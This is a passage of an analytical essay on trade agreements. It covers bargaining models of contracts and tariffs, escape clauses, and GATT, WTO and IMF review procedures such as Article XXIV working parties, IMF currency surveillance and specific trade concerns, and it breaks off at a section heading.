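In Hart and Moore's simplest example, a buyer needs one unit of some input, which will be worth 20 to the buyer if the buyer invests first. The seller's cost will be either 10 or 16, with equal odds. Both parties will see the cost, but no court can verify it, and either party can refuse to trade. If they trade, they split the gain equally wherever the contract allows it. The table shows the outcomes under three arrangements, before subtracting the cost of the investment. Hart and Moore work out the results for the two contracts,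 and the top row applies the same bargaining rule without a contract.

| Agreed in advance | Price if cost is 10 | Price if cost is 16 | Buyer's expected gain | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 18 | 3.5 | 7 |
| A price between 10 and 16 | 15 | 16 | 4.5 | 7 |
| A price of 10 | 10 | No trade | 5 | 5 |

When the cost is 10, there is a gain of 10 to share, and bargaining leads to a price of 15 unless the contract rules that price out. When the cost is 16, free bargaining would lead to a price of 18, but the open contract caps the price at 16. Under the open contract, the buyer therefore gains 5 when the cost is low and 4 when it is high, or 4.5 on average. With a fixed price of 10, the buyer gains 10 when the cost is low and nothing when it is high, because the seller then refuses to trade. The fixed price loses a sale worth 4 but raises the buyer's average gain to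 5.

The buyer alone pays for the investment, so it invests only if its own gain covers the cost. If the investment costs 3, the parties don't need a contract. If it costs 4, they need the ceiling of 16. If it costs between 4.5 and 5, the ceiling isn't enough, and they need the fixed price for at least part of their relationship, although it wastes some trades. If it costs 6, the buyer won't invest under any of these arrangements, although the trade would bring the two of them 7.

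Hart and Moore add, in passing, that contracts which neither rule anything out nor rule anything in are worthless. To rule something in, a contract must provide a way to choose an outcome, such as giving one party the right to pick from a menu. A duty to negotiate provides no such way, and without a substantive limit it doesn't rule anything out either. In their model, then, a treaty that only obliges governments to talk would leave them where they started, in the top row of the table.

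They don't conclude that a contract should settle everything. In their main example, an impresario hires a pianist before knowing whether Bach or Shostakovich will suit the concert. The right composer is worth 20 to the impresario and costs the pianist 10 to play, while Mozart is a compromise worth 17 at a cost of 9. With no contract, they bargain to the right composer and a price of 15, which leaves the impresario 5. A contract for "any music" at 12.5 still gets the right composer and leaves the impresario 7.5. A contract for Mozart at 9 leaves the impresario 8 but reduces the total gain from 10 to 8. Setting the price of "any music" below 12.5 would backfire, because the pianist would hold out for a programme easier to play.

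Price is the most important thing to fix because the parties' interests in it are directly opposed, whereas both have some interest in good music. In Rodrik's formula for beggar-thy-neighbour policies, T is the part of a policy's effect that one country gains and the other loses, so it resembles the price in a contract. Hart and Moore's reasoning would therefore support limiting policies that work mainly through T and leaving more freedom elsewhere. That is close to what Rodrik and Walt propose, but only if governments agree in advance which policies work mainly through T.

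### When the investors live in a small country

Governments face a version of this problem when their firms prepare for trade with a larger neighbour. In 1988 Marjorie Bowker, a retired judge, campaigned against Canada's free trade agreement with the United States. The agreement let either country leave without cause on six months' notice. Bowker argued that Canadian firms would rebuild their factories and retrain their workers for the American market, and that the United States could then extract concessions by threatening to leave.

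McLaren (1997), in *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade*, modeled this argument. A small and a large country can each make two goods. In the first period, workers choose an industry and cannot switch later. In the second, the countries trade under either the tariffs they would choose in a trade war or a deal they negotiate, and everyone knows from the start which it will be.

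If the talks fail, the countries end up in a trade war, which is the disagreement point in the bargaining. Ordinarily, negotiation can't leave a country worse off than its disagreement point, since it can refuse the deal. But here the prospect of talks changes the disagreement point itself. Workers who expect a deal move into the export industry, and the small country comes to depend on selling to the large one. By the time the talks begin, failure would be a disaster for the small country and a minor loss for the large one.

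The small country can end up worse off than if everyone had expected a trade war, or even no trade at all. This happens if its exports are a poor substitute for its imports, or if the two economies are too similar to gain much from trade. In an earlier version of the paper, McLaren (1994) found an extreme case in which the large country ends up with all of the small country's wealth. If the two economies are different enough and consumers can easily replace one good with the other, the ordinary gains from trade outweigh the harm and the small country benefits from talks.

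The buyer in Hart and Moore's model anticipates the problem and doesn't invest. The workers in McLaren's model invest anyway, because each is too small to affect the talks and the whole country bears the loss of bargaining power. A small country may therefore want to protect the industries that compete with imports until the talks are over, or promise never to negotiate. If it can't avoid negotiating, it needs to agree on terms before its firms invest.

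Canada's agreement limited tariffs, but a limit that the other side can cancel in six months gives little protection to a factory built to last thirty years. After 2017, the United States threatened to leave the successor agreement, NAFTA, and obtained a new treaty in which Canada opened its dairy market a little further. Bowker had described this kind of threat, but the concession was far smaller than McLaren's extreme case would suggest.

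The risk depends on how easily exporters could switch to other customers. McLaren cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that Nazi Germany had deliberately made itself the main customer of several small countries so that they could not refuse its demands. Hirschman also noted that New Zealand's butter producers had hardly any market outside England. The length of the agreement also matters. *Duration and Term Structure of Trade Agreements* predicts that governments will prefer a fixed term when investments are specific to trade in one standard good, because a fixed term protects the initial investment and lets them reconsider later ones. When an agreement covers many sectors, governments are more likely to make it open-ended and let either side end it with notice.

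### Ceilings and escape clauses

A limit can help a weaker country even if nobody ever reaches it. Suppose two countries bargain over how to share 10. If the talks fail, the large one gets 4 and the small one gets nothing. They split the remaining 6 equally, so the large country ends up with 7 and the small one with 3. Now suppose an earlier treaty caps the large country's tariff, so that the small country would get 2 if the talks failed, while the large one would still get 4. Only 4 remains to be split, so the large country ends up with 6 and the small one with 4. The small country gains because it would no longer be left with nothing if the talks failed.

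Tariff bindings are ceilings, not exact rates, and two models explain why. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger model governments that make promises before they know how much pressure for protection they will face. When the pressure comes, only the government facing it can tell how strong it is. Bagwell's *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements and Private Information* also finds advantages in setting a maximum tariff rather than an exact one.

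For example, a government might want a tariff of 5% on steel in a quiet year and 20% when its steelmakers are in trouble. A treaty that set the rate at exactly 10% would force it to charge more than it wanted in quiet years, which would also hurt its trading partners. A ceiling of 10% would constrain the government only when it wanted to go higher. Its partners could check the tariff without having to judge how much trouble the steelmakers were in.

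*Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements and Private Information* also identifies a drawback of tariff ceilings. A government that applies a very low tariff shows that it faces little pressure for protection, and others may infer that it would be slow to retaliate against them. It may therefore keep its tariff higher than it would like to look tougher. So governments still need to understand what others want, even with a ceiling.

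A regime can collapse under a rigid limit when it would have survived under a looser one. In the tariff game with δ at 0.9, a government that cheats loses 18 from permanent punishment, which easily deters it when it would gain 2 by cheating. But suppose that one year a banking crisis makes protection worth 20 more than keeping the tariff low. The government cheats, and both countries charge high tariffs forever after. They could have avoided this with an escape clause that let either country raise its tariff for one year if it paid the other 3. In an ordinary year, neither government would pay 3 to gain 2. In the crisis, the government would pay 3 to gain 20, and low tariffs would return a year later.

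Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that escape clauses make agreements more durable as long as governments must give something up to use them. In 2005 Rosendorff extended the argument to the WTO's dispute procedure, which lets a government break a rule, accept a limited penalty and remain a member. In the model of *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, limits on how soon a government can use the clause again also give it a reason to save the clause for real emergencies, even though other governments can't tell which emergencies are real.

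*Arbitration and Renegotiation in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar 2016) compares two ways of deciding what a government owes when it departs from its commitments. Under a property rule, the government needs the other side's consent to depart, so the two bargain with no set terms. Under a liability rule, it can depart without consent but must accept retaliation up to a level set by an arbitrator. The arbitrator in the model is impartial but can err, because it receives only an imperfect signal of the political pressure on the government.

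Beshkar finds that the property rule leads to too much retaliation. A government that can withhold its consent will insist on at least full compensation for its loss. But trade retaliation is a wasteful form of compensation because it reduces trade further. An agreement should therefore use just enough of it to discourage needless breaches, and in the model that amount is less than the victim's full loss. Some defiance of rulings is therefore normal and doesn't mean the system has failed. Beshkar cites figures showing that the losing government allegedly failed to comply at once in about a fifth of the WTO disputes with a final ruling.

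Rodrik and Walt would also limit how an injured state may respond, but they let that state judge for itself what a "well-calibrated" response is. In Beshkar's model, the arbitrator's judgement is useful because it is impartial, so both governments can rely on what it announces even if it is no better informed than they are. Without an arbitrator, each government would have to trust the other's account of its own motives.

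### Where the models may fail

These results depend on incompatible assumptions about renegotiation. Klimenko and colleagues assume that governments cannot stop themselves from renegotiating, while Hart and Moore assume that the parties to a contract can. If Hart and Moore's buyer and seller could reopen their contract, and either could still refuse to trade, they would bargain back to prices of 15 and 18. The buyer would expect 3.5 again, and the contract would have achieved nothing. If the governments in the tariff game could commit not to forgive a breach, they would need no outside institution. Beshkar lets the parties renegotiate but assumes that an outsider can enforce the tariffs they agree on.

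Governments probably fall between these extremes. No court can stop two of them from revising a treaty they both dislike, and a new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's threats. But trade talks are slow, and voters can make it hard for a leader to forgive a foreign government quickly. A "year" in the tariff game is the time a cheat has before others respond. If they respond within weeks and a settlement takes months, the cheat loses more than it gains, even though nobody has imposed a delay. The regular meetings of a procedure-only regime could therefore encourage breaches, by speeding up settlements and reducing what a cheat loses.

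Patience can also make a deal harder to reach. The tariff game leaves this out because it begins with both governments already agreed on low tariffs, while real governments first have to choose among many possible deals. A government that cares a lot about the future is easier to hold to a deal, but it also has more reason to hold out for a better one, since it will live with the terms for a long time.

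A more serious limitation is that procedure has almost no role in the simplest models. Keck and Schropp list five standard assumptions: any breach brings permanent punishment, circumstances never change, everyone has the same information, governments are fully rational, and bargaining costs nothing. Under these assumptions, disputes would never occur, so nobody would need a place to discuss them. Procedure becomes useful once governments have different information. If imports of a product suddenly fall, for example, the exporting country may not know whether demand has collapsed or the importer has introduced a hidden barrier. A neutral body that can find out may prevent a trade war over a misunderstanding.

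Information can also strengthen punishment. Maggi argues that the WTO can support cooperation without enforcing anything, partly by helping countries build reputations with all of its members. Suppose a country that cheats one partner also loses a year of low tariffs with another, and that it values both relationships equally. At δ = 0.9 it then loses 3.6 instead of 1.8, which is enough to deter it. Keck and Schropp compare this kind of service to that of the law merchants of medieval Italy, who told traders about the records of people they had never dealt with. Sharing such information requires no tariff ceiling, but the other members have to agree on what counts as cheating, which is much easier with a ceiling.

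In all of these models, talks don't change what governments want. A government that cheats in the tariff game gets 5 whatever its partner has said. But governments can be wrong about their own interests. If a government learned that a high tariff was worth 2 to it, not 5, it would keep its tariff low without any threat of punishment. Rodrik tried this kind of persuasion when he replied to Miran that Americans were mostly paying for the tariffs themselves.

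## Review without an agreed standard: trade and exchange rates

In the bargaining models, procedure becomes useful once governments have different information, and review is the usual way for them to find out what the others are doing. Most reviews of national policy follow similar steps. A government reports what it has done or plans to do, or a secretariat writes the report for it. Other members ask questions and the government answers. The review ends with a written result, which may be a finding on whether the policy is acceptable or only a record of who said what.

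A finding requires a standard and somebody with the authority to apply it. If members can't agree on what the standard means, or the government under review can block a finding, reviewers can ask questions but not reach a conclusion. Trade and monetary officials have decades of experience with such reviews. Their regimes all contain some binding law, so none runs on procedure alone, but many of their reviews have ended without a finding, as any review in a procedure-only regime would have to.

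### Customs unions and free-trade areas

The members of a free-trade area drop the tariffs between them. In a customs union, they also charge outsiders a common tariff. Either arrangement breaks the most-favoured-nation norm, since outsiders don't get the same treatment, but GATT's Article XXIV allowed both on conditions. A customs union's duties on outsiders could not "on the whole" be higher or more restrictive than the "general incidence" of its members' earlier duties. The members also had to free "substantially all" the trade between them.

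These phrases are hard to apply. Suppose one country imports $90 million of cars at a 5% tariff, its neighbour imports $10 million at 25%, and they form a union with a common tariff of 12%. The new tariff is lower than the simple average of the old ones, 15%, but higher than their import-weighted average, 7%, so whether the union has raised its barriers depends on the choice of average.

A working party of GATT members examined each agreement. In May 1993, for example, GATT's council set up a working party on the customs union between the Czech Republic and Slovakia. According to GATT's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Customs Union between the Czech Republic* (1993), members received the text, had until 2 July to send written questions, and were to examine the union in the light of GATT's rules and report back. The review could in theory have had serious consequences. If members found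 that an interim agreement would not lead to a full union or free-trade area in a reasonable time, they had to recommend changes, and the parties could not keep the agreement in force unless they were prepared to make those changes.

By the end of 1994, 69 working parties had reported. The WTO counted six that agreed the arrangement met the conditions. Other counts give only one, the Czech–Slovak union, which was an especially easy case because the two countries had been one until the end of 1992. Most of the other reports only set out the opposing views. Working parties decided by consensus and included the parties to the agreement, who could therefore block any finding against themselves. The legal scholar Kenneth Dam, quoted by the political scientist Chase, called Article XXIV "a failure, if not a fiasco". When six European countries founded the European Economic Community, GATT members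 decided in 1958 to concentrate on practical problems and set aside the legal question, and they never ruled on it.

In 1994 governments tried to make the test more precise by telling reviewers to compare weighted average tariffs. This would settle the car example, but a finding still needed consensus, and the WTO committee that took over the reviews in 1996 couldn't reach it either. Meanwhile the agreements multiplied. Devuyst and Serdarevic (2008) count 380 that governments had notified by July 2007, and about 20 more operating without notification.

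The WTO then stopped trying to decide whether each regional trade agreement was legal. Its members adopted the WTO's *Transparency Mechanism for Regional Trade Agreements* (2006), under which the secretariat prepares a factual description of each agreement and members discuss it without having to reach a ruling. These discussions continue, and members reviewed five agreements at one meeting in March 2026, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *WTO members review five regional trade agreements, discuss transparency issues* (2026).

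The Article XXIV review has therefore lasted, but there is little sign that it ever stopped or changed an agreement. It probably never had much influence to lose, so "drift" is the wrong word for this. Some governments may have drafted their agreements with Article XXIV in mind, but the working parties' reports would not show it.

### Import restrictions and India's reserves

GATT also let a country that was short of foreign currency restrict its imports, provided it consulted the other members regularly. The restrictions could be no stricter than necessary to stop a serious fall in the country's reserves or rebuild them to a reasonable level. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) advised on whether the reserves were adequate, so these consultations had a better standard than the working parties did.

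It is harder to say whether the talks led governments to remove restrictions. Patterson and Patterson (1994), in *The Road from GATT to MTO*, credit GATT with removing a huge number of import quotas and similar limits. The United States asked for consultations about Italy's import restrictions in 1960, and Israel did the same a year later. Both times, according to GATT records, Italy lifted restrictions on a number of items. These talks took place under a general consultation clause, but they show what such talks could achieve at the time. However, Western Europe's reserves were recovering, so governments were already losing their main reason for the restrictions.

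GATT's informality also had a drawback. Patterson and Patterson explain that from 1961, members negotiated a series of textile agreements that directly contravened GATT's rules on quotas and discrimination. GATT's own secretariat serviced the agreements, and GATT's council received reports on them.

Consultation became routine for developing countries. From 1972 they could use a simplified procedure that relied mainly on a written statement, and some kept their restrictions for decades. In 1997 India still restricted imports under 2,714 tariff headings. The IMF advised that India's reserves were no longer inadequate, and India offered to phase out the restrictions over several years. The United States wanted them removed sooner, and because the committee worked by consensus, it reached no conclusion.

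The United States then took the case to dispute settlement. The WTO panel consulted the IMF, which reported that India had held $25.1 billion in reserves in November 1997, when $16 billion would have been adequate. India argued that the committee, not judges, should decide such questions. It lost before the panel in April 1999 and again on appeal that August. It lifted the last of the disputed restrictions by April 2001.

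The committee and the court applied the same standard, but the court could make a finding without India's consent. The ruling's effect was smaller than it looks, because India had been opening its economy since 1991 and had already promised several other trading partners that it would remove the restrictions by 2003. The lawsuit probably brought that date forward by about two years. It also turned a promise to some partners into an obligation that India could not easily postpone.

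### The Trade Policy Review Mechanism

Curzon Price (1992), in *New Institutional Developments in GATT*, noted that another weakness was GATT's lack of a public prosecutor. A government could therefore break the rules freely unless another government complained, and governments with something to hide were reluctant to start complaining. Japan, a frequent target of discriminatory restrictions, joined in 1955 but did not use the dispute procedure until 1988.

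GATT set up the Trade Policy Review Mechanism in 1989 to examine each country's trade policy as a whole. It originally reviewed the four largest traders (the United States, the European Community, Japan and Canada) every two years, the next sixteen every four years and the rest every six. For each review, the government wrote one report and the secretariat wrote another. The secretariat's report took about ten months of staff time, including a visit of a week or two to the country's capital. The council then spent a day discussing the review. Two appointed discussants asked difficult questions, other participants could join in, and the government replied. GATT published the reports and a summary of the discussion that identified which countries made each comment.

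The reviewers examined how a policy affected the trading system, not whether it broke the rules. Curzon Price supposed that governments would not have agreed to the reviews otherwise. The WTO agreement later made explicit that the mechanism is not meant to be a basis for enforcing specific obligations or settling disputes, or to impose new commitments.

Curzon Price expected the reviews to do some good even so, because cheating would be harder to hide. John Jackson, a leading authority on trade law, expected little effect on compliance and feared that the reviews might even weaken it by drawing attention away from legal obligations. Jackson's fear looks exaggerated, since governments brought more than 500 disputes to the WTO in its first 23 years, though that reflects the WTO's stronger courts more than the reviews. Curzon Price's hope is difficult to test because every member is reviewed,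 leaving no unreviewed countries for comparison. The largest traders are reviewed more often, but they differ from the rest in too many other ways. Members have appraised the mechanism several times since 1999 and have been satisfied with it, but this is weak evidence that it works, because they would probably also be satisfied with reviews that put no pressure on them.

These reviews work best if governments also report new measures as they adopt them, which they do unevenly. Governments sent the WTO a record 5,206 notifications about technical standards in 2025, more than half of all notifications to the organization, according to Business and Maritime West Africa. For food safety and animal and plant health, Food Safety News' *Countries gather at WTO meeting to discuss safe trade* (2025) gives a total of 2,147 notifications in 2024, also a record, but these came from only 70 of the WTO's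 166 members. Reporting of subsidies is particularly poor, with more than half of the members missing the deadline in recent rounds. A government that reports a subsidy gives evidence to any rival that wants to sue, so the threat of litigation can discourage reporting and make this part of a review worse.

### Exchange rates after fixed parities

Under the Bretton Woods rules, a country declared a fixed value for its currency and needed the IMF's agreement for a large change. After those rules collapsed, governments amended the IMF's charter. Since 1978, each member has chosen its own exchange-rate arrangement under Article IV and notified the IMF of it. The IMF must exercise "firm surveillance" over members' exchange-rate policies, which in practice means regular consultations, a staff report and a discussion by its executive board.

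Governments disagreed from the start about what IMF surveillance was for. According to the IMF's own history, American officials wanted to stop countries from manipulating exchange rates against market pressure, while French officials wanted to encourage policies that would keep rates stable. They left the principles to be worked out through experience.

One remaining limit is that members must avoid manipulating exchange rates to gain an unfair competitive advantage or to prevent the balance of payments from adjusting. The IMF's lawyers called the exchange-rate obligations "hard", unlike those on domestic policy, but added that the IMF can find manipulation only if it determines the member's intent. The IMF's 1977 principles, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Currency Manipulation* (2010), gave a sign to look for, "protracted large-scale intervention in one direction" in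 currency markets. A central bank that buys dollars every month for years is probably holding its own currency down, but it may say, perhaps truthfully, that it is building reserves against a crisis. Stiglitz and Rodrik ran into the same difficulty with beggar-thy-neighbour policies.

The IMF has never found a member guilty of currency manipulation (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A Congressional Research Service (2022) briefing describes two common explanations, that intent is hard to establish and that the penalties, which range from loss of IMF funding to suspension of voting rights and expulsion, may be too severe to use. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the lack of guilty findings about whether any member has manipulated a currency.

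In *IMF Exchange Rate Policy Advice* (2017), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office recalled its finding from ten years earlier that the IMF had been "not as effective as it needed to be" in exchange-rate surveillance between 1999 and 2005.

In 2007 the IMF tried to make its reviews more conclusive. New guidance told staff to use specific labels where they applied, such as "fundamental misalignment" for an exchange rate far from its proper level. The IMF's *The 2007 Surveillance Decision* (2009) reports that governments at risk of a label argued with staff about it so intensely that the talks neglected the rest of their economic policy. Consultations with a few countries fell far behind schedule, so the IMF gave less attention to exchange rates in some of the cases that mattered most. There were also signs that fear of the labels had made some reports less candid. In 2009 management dropped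 the requirement and reserved findings of a breach for "the most egregious cases".

This experience counts against the idea that adding a verdict at the end can fix a weak review. The IMF's staff had no agreed way to measure misalignment, and the governments concerned could delay the consultation. Under those conditions, the verdict made the earlier steps worse. However, the IMF had its own reasons to prefer quiet persuasion, and its evaluators' assessment of the years before 2007 gives little reason to think that persuasion had been working well.

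The IMF now publishes estimates of currency misalignment without issuing verdicts. Its staff estimate a country's current account (roughly exports minus imports, plus net income from abroad), adjusted for the business cycle. They compare this with a "norm" that would suit the country's circumstances, then calculate how far the currency would have to move to close the gap. In the 2026 estimates, China had a surplus of 3.6% of GDP and a norm of 0.6%, a gap of 3% of GDP. If each 1% rise in the currency reduced the surplus by about 0.14% of GDP, the renminbi would have to rise by about 21%. The IMF estimates that it is undervalued by 21.3%, up from 8.5% a year before, and that the dollar is overvalued by 19.9%.

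In OMFIF's *IMF and exchange rates* (2026), Mark Sobel, a former US Treasury official, calls these figures staggering and complains that the IMF's report avoids discussing them fully. He also sees a flaw in the norm, because a country that runs surpluses for years accumulates foreign assets, and the model treats those assets as a reason for it to run a larger surplus. Past surpluses therefore make the present undervaluation look smaller.

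Even a perfect estimate would not show manipulation. Sobel attributes the dollar's overvaluation partly to American budget deficits and the appeal of American financial markets, which nobody would call manipulation. The estimates can help governments argue about their policies, but they don't identify a breach. The IMF also can't use loan conditions to get Washington or Beijing to change policy, because neither needs a loan from it.

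### Specific trade concerns

Two WTO committees have done much better. One deals with food safety and animal and plant health, the other with technical barriers to trade, such as product standards, labels and tests. Members must notify the WTO of many of their new rules while these are still drafts, and any other member can raise a "specific trade concern" about any of these rules.

Holzer (2018), in *Addressing Tensions and Avoiding Disputes*, explains how this works in the committee on technical barriers. The procedure grew out of a clause that gives members the opportunity to consult, and the WTO's agreements don't prescribe it. The practice is older than the WTO. In 1980 the United States complained in the equivalent GATT committee that British poultry rules gave British plants two years to adjust and American plants none. Today a government that wants to raise a concern informs the secretariat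 and the other government at least two weeks before a meeting, and the secretariat circulates an agenda. The two governments usually talk privately just before the meeting, and if they settle the matter, it comes off the agenda. Otherwise each reads out a prepared statement, and other members may add their support.

Members raised 548 concerns in this committee between 1995 and 2017, and only 15, under 3%, went on to formal disputes. *In the Shadow of the DSU*, by Horn and Mavroidis, likewise concludes that the two committees seem to do a lot to defuse conflicts. Most drafts never cause trouble. Wolfe (2020), in *Reforming WTO Conflict Management*, counts 34,000 notifications of technical measures up to early 2019, 580 concerns and six disputes that went through appeal.

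Individual cases provide better evidence of policy changes than the absence of a lawsuit, which doesn't prove that anyone changed a policy. Between 2013 and 2016, twelve members objected at eleven consecutive meetings to Chile's plan for warning labels on food high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. According to Holzer, the discussions influenced the label's final design and helped extend the phase-in period to several years. Thirty-four members raised the European Union's chemicals law, REACH, and influenced its drafting. After it took effect in 2007, the EU added help for small firms and developing countries. India repeatedly modified and postponed its certification scheme for tyres. These reviews were effective, but Chileans may not have benefited from waiting longer for the labels.

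Other governments listened but went ahead with their plans. In December 2018 the EU notified its plan to stop approving chlorothalonil, a fungicide. Wolfe reports that six members sent comments in February, and that in March three submitted written questions and seven spoke at the meeting. The EU answered, and members raised the matter at two further meetings. The EU still withdrew the approval in 2019.

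Nobody knows exactly how many concerns end in a settlement. Members reported 41 food-safety concerns as resolved in 2024, when they discussed 80, but the 41 may include concerns from earlier years. The WTO's goods council hears concerns on a wider range of subjects, and Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting* reports that 108 of them, about half of the relevant total, were resolved or partly resolved. Many others disappear from the agenda. Wolfe warns that some of these may have ended in a private deal that helps one exporter and leaves the rest facing the same barrier, which would explain why the parties keep quiet about it.

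The benefits are also uneven. By the end of 2017, 73 members had never raised a technical concern, nearly all of them poorer countries. At one meeting that November, the EU took part in raising 35 of the 57 concerns discussed.

### Does the threat of litigation explain it?

The obvious explanation for the committees' success is that binding rules back them. A government that ignores a concern may have to defend its measure before a panel, so it prefers to compromise. Members often phrase their concerns as legal claims, and the food companies and associations that opposed Chile's labels threatened to sue. Wolfe suggests that the prospect of a dispute can also help trade officials persuade colleagues at home to amend a draft. He cites research showing that up to two thirds of the food-safety and technical matters that ended in formal disputes had first come up as concerns.

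But binding rules also stood behind reviews that achieved much less.

| Review | Binding rule behind it | Possible to sue over the policy? | Usual stage of the policy | Sign of changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs unions and free-trade areas | Yes, but vague | Yes, though rarely done | Already agreed | Little |
| Import restrictions to protect reserves | Yes | Yes | In force | Some early on; in India, mainly after the ruling |
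| Trade Policy Review Mechanism | None that the reviewers apply | Not on the basis of the review | In force | Hard to detect |
| IMF surveillance | Yes, but requires proof of intent | No | In force | Little |
| Specific trade concerns | Yes | Yes | Often a draft | Many amendments |

The possibility of a lawsuit can't be the whole explanation, since governments could also sue over free-trade agreements. Timing matters as well. In *The Role of WTO Committees through the Lens of Specific Trade Concerns*, Cássehgari Possada, Ganne and Piermartini (2022) studied 555 concerns from 1995 to 2018 and found that those about drafts were less likely to become disputes than those about adopted measures. A ministry can change a measure more easily while it is still a draft, before firms have adapted to it and politicians have defended it in public. The Oslo Convention's notice period relied on the same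 idea. The figures don't prove that early discussion prevents disputes, though, because the governments that notify their drafts may also be the ones most willing to change them.

Much of the committees' work requires no threat. From 1995 to 2016, governments raised technical concerns most often to ask for further information or clarification (351 times), followed by complaints about unnecessary barriers to trade (315 times). Some problems are honest mistakes, and the regulator is glad to hear of them. The low rate of escalation also partly reflects selection. Holzer finds 35 disputes involving technical barriers that governments filed without first raising a concern in the committee. If the most determined complainants often file disputes directly, the committee gets the easier cases.

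A better test began when the WTO lost its appeals body in December 2019. If the threat of litigation held the system together, governments should have become less willing to use it, but they have not. Members raised 40 new technical concerns in 2025, about as many as in a typical year before 2019, and sent roughly twice as many notifications of technical measures as in 2017. Food-safety concerns reached a record 80 in 2024, and Food Safety News' *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting* (2026) reports 79 at the June 2026 meeting, up from 71 the previous November.

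These figures suggest that governments will submit notifications and ask questions without a fully working court. They don't show whether governments still give way when challenged. A long agenda could even be a bad sign, if old concerns are piling up because governments no longer fear a ruling. Panels also still hear cases, so the threat of a ruling has weakened but not disappeared.

The rules may also matter because they give both sides a common test. When a delegate argues that a label restricts trade more than necessary, the other government has already accepted that this would be a fault, so the two can discuss whether a smaller label would work. The IMF's staff and the Chinese authorities had no comparable agreement about when a currency is misaligned. A shared test could survive the loss of a court, at least for a while, but a procedure-only regime would have no such test.

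It also has little effect when a government has already decided on its policy. Members have complained about import restrictions over mad cow disease since June 2004 and had raised the issue 53 times by early 2025.

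## Negotiation with and without binding limits: GATT, the WTO and APEC

For more than fifty years, trade lawyers have argued about how much of GATT's success came from its rules and how much from the bargaining around them. A regime with no limits might do nearly as well if that success came mostly from bargaining, but it would lack most of what made GATT useful if the success came mostly from the rules.

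### From power to rules

In a memorandum for the US Senate, *MTN and the Legal Institutions of International Trade* (1979), John Jackson, the best-known advocate of rules, compared two ways to settle a dispute over imported radios. In the first, the two countries bargain from their relative power. Either may bring in foreign aid, military matters or threats against other goods, and a small country will hesitate to challenge a large one that buys most of its exports. In the second, they argue about what an earlier treaty obliges the importing country to do. They still negotiate, and usually settle in private, but both expect an impartial third party to apply the treaty if they fail. In bargaining theory, the treaty and the third party change the disagreement point.

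Jackson preferred rules partly because so many private firms depend on trade policy. A manufacturer considering building a factory for export needs some idea of the barriers it will face in ten years. Rules also let junior officials handle routine matters, and they give a government a reason to refuse an industry that wants protection.

The officials who ran GATT were less convinced. According to Patterson and Patterson, its first head, Eric Wyndham White, believed that GATT existed to reduce trade barriers through negotiation, and that strict adherence to legal norms did little to help. His successor, Olivier Long, also doubted that legalism helped to free trade. The best argument for their view is that governments promise more when nobody will hold them to every word. Jackson accepted part of this. He thought that negotiators in the 1970s had used vague terms to hide disagreements, and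 that they might not have reached an agreement otherwise. But he also thought the vagueness would leave firms uncertain and push more decisions to senior politicians.

Waincymer (1989), in *GATT Dispute Settlement*, called the two camps legalists and pragmatists. He observed that no serious commentator believed either that law played no part in trade relations or that it could solve every dispute, although negotiators used both arguments when it suited them. He answered the objection that trade rules take away sovereignty with the example of tax treaties. Two countries often have the right to tax the same profit. Each gives up part of that right so that double taxation does not discourage trade, and each lets the other's courts interpret the treaty. Tax treaties are an easier case than tariffs, though, because a firm with two tax bills can go to an ordinary court, while an exporter facing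 an illegal tariff usually has to persuade its own government to complain.

### A General Agreement on Better Bargaining

In his 1971 article *GATT or GABB?*, the legal scholar Robert Hudec took the pragmatic view to its conclusion. GABB stood for a General Agreement on Better Bargaining. Hudec asked what would remain if governments gave up GATT's code of conduct and kept the agreement only as a place to negotiate.

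Without GATT's general clauses, governments could still exchange tariff cuts, but a cut is worth little if the government can take it back in another form. A country could promise a 10% tariff on shoes and then impose a quota, or a sales tax that applied only to foreign shoes. Jackson explained that GATT's drafters thought of it mainly as an agreement to cut tariffs and added the general clauses to stop this kind of avoidance. Without them, exporting countries would have to bargain for the same concession again every time the importing country found a new way around it.

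A regime that consisted only of bargaining would also give governments more reason to keep barriers they did not otherwise want, as "bargaining chips". Jackson noticed governments doing this even with the code in place. Major negotiating rounds came about ten years apart, and governments increasingly kept harmful measures so that they would have something to offer in the next one.

It would also have little to offer countries with nothing to trade. Lamp (2013), in *Lawmaking in the Multilateral Trading System*, retells an episode from the WTO's 2003 conference in Cancún. A new group of developing countries presented its demands to Robert Zoellick, the US trade representative, who wrote them down and asked the delegates to continue. They didn't understand, so he explained that in a trade negotiation they also had to say what they would give in return. Nobody answered, and he left. The demands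 included cuts to farm subsidies, on which the existing rules already favoured rich countries, and Lamp thinks the delegates could plausibly have asked for those cuts without offering anything in return. He suspects they said nothing because everyone in the room assumed that trade negotiation means exchanging concessions.

A supporter of GABB could reply that tariffs fell even though governments constantly broke the code. Jackson himself lists many breaches. Farm trade had never really followed the rules. GATT usually forbade extra tariffs to protect the balance of payments, but governments had charged them so often that everyone understood they could ignore the rule.

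### Weak courts and real ceilings

GATT's main achievement was to lower trade barriers. Staiger (2021), in *A World Trading System for the Twenty-First Century*, credits the commitments made in GATT's eight rounds with helping to dismantle the barriers of the 1920s and 1930s. By the time governments had carried out the last round, average tariffs on industrial goods were below 4% and most import quotas were gone.

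This record can't count as a success for procedure alone, because governments wrote the tariff cuts down as bindings. It does suggest that limits can work without a strong court. Under GATT, the losing government could veto any ruling. Hudec and two colleagues later reviewed the 207 complaints that governments brought to GATT between 1948 and 1989. When a complaint was valid, meaning that a panel upheld it or the other government conceded, the complaining country got full satisfaction about 60% of the time and partial satisfaction in roughly another 30% of cases. The rate of outright failure was higher in the 1980s, at nearly one in five.

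Waincymer asked whether a dispute is settled when the losing government removes only part of a protective measure. Counting such disputes as settled raises Hudec's success rate from 60% to almost 90%. The rate also covers only the cases that governments chose to bring. Jackson reported that many governments had hesitated or refused to use the procedure because they doubted its fairness, and because a small country that retaliated against a large one would hardly hurt it. Even a strong complainant could wait years. The European Community objected to an American tax break for exporters in 1973. A panel found against the tax break in 1976, but Congress did not replace it until 1984, and the replacement also turned out to be illegal.

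### Evading the limits by agreement

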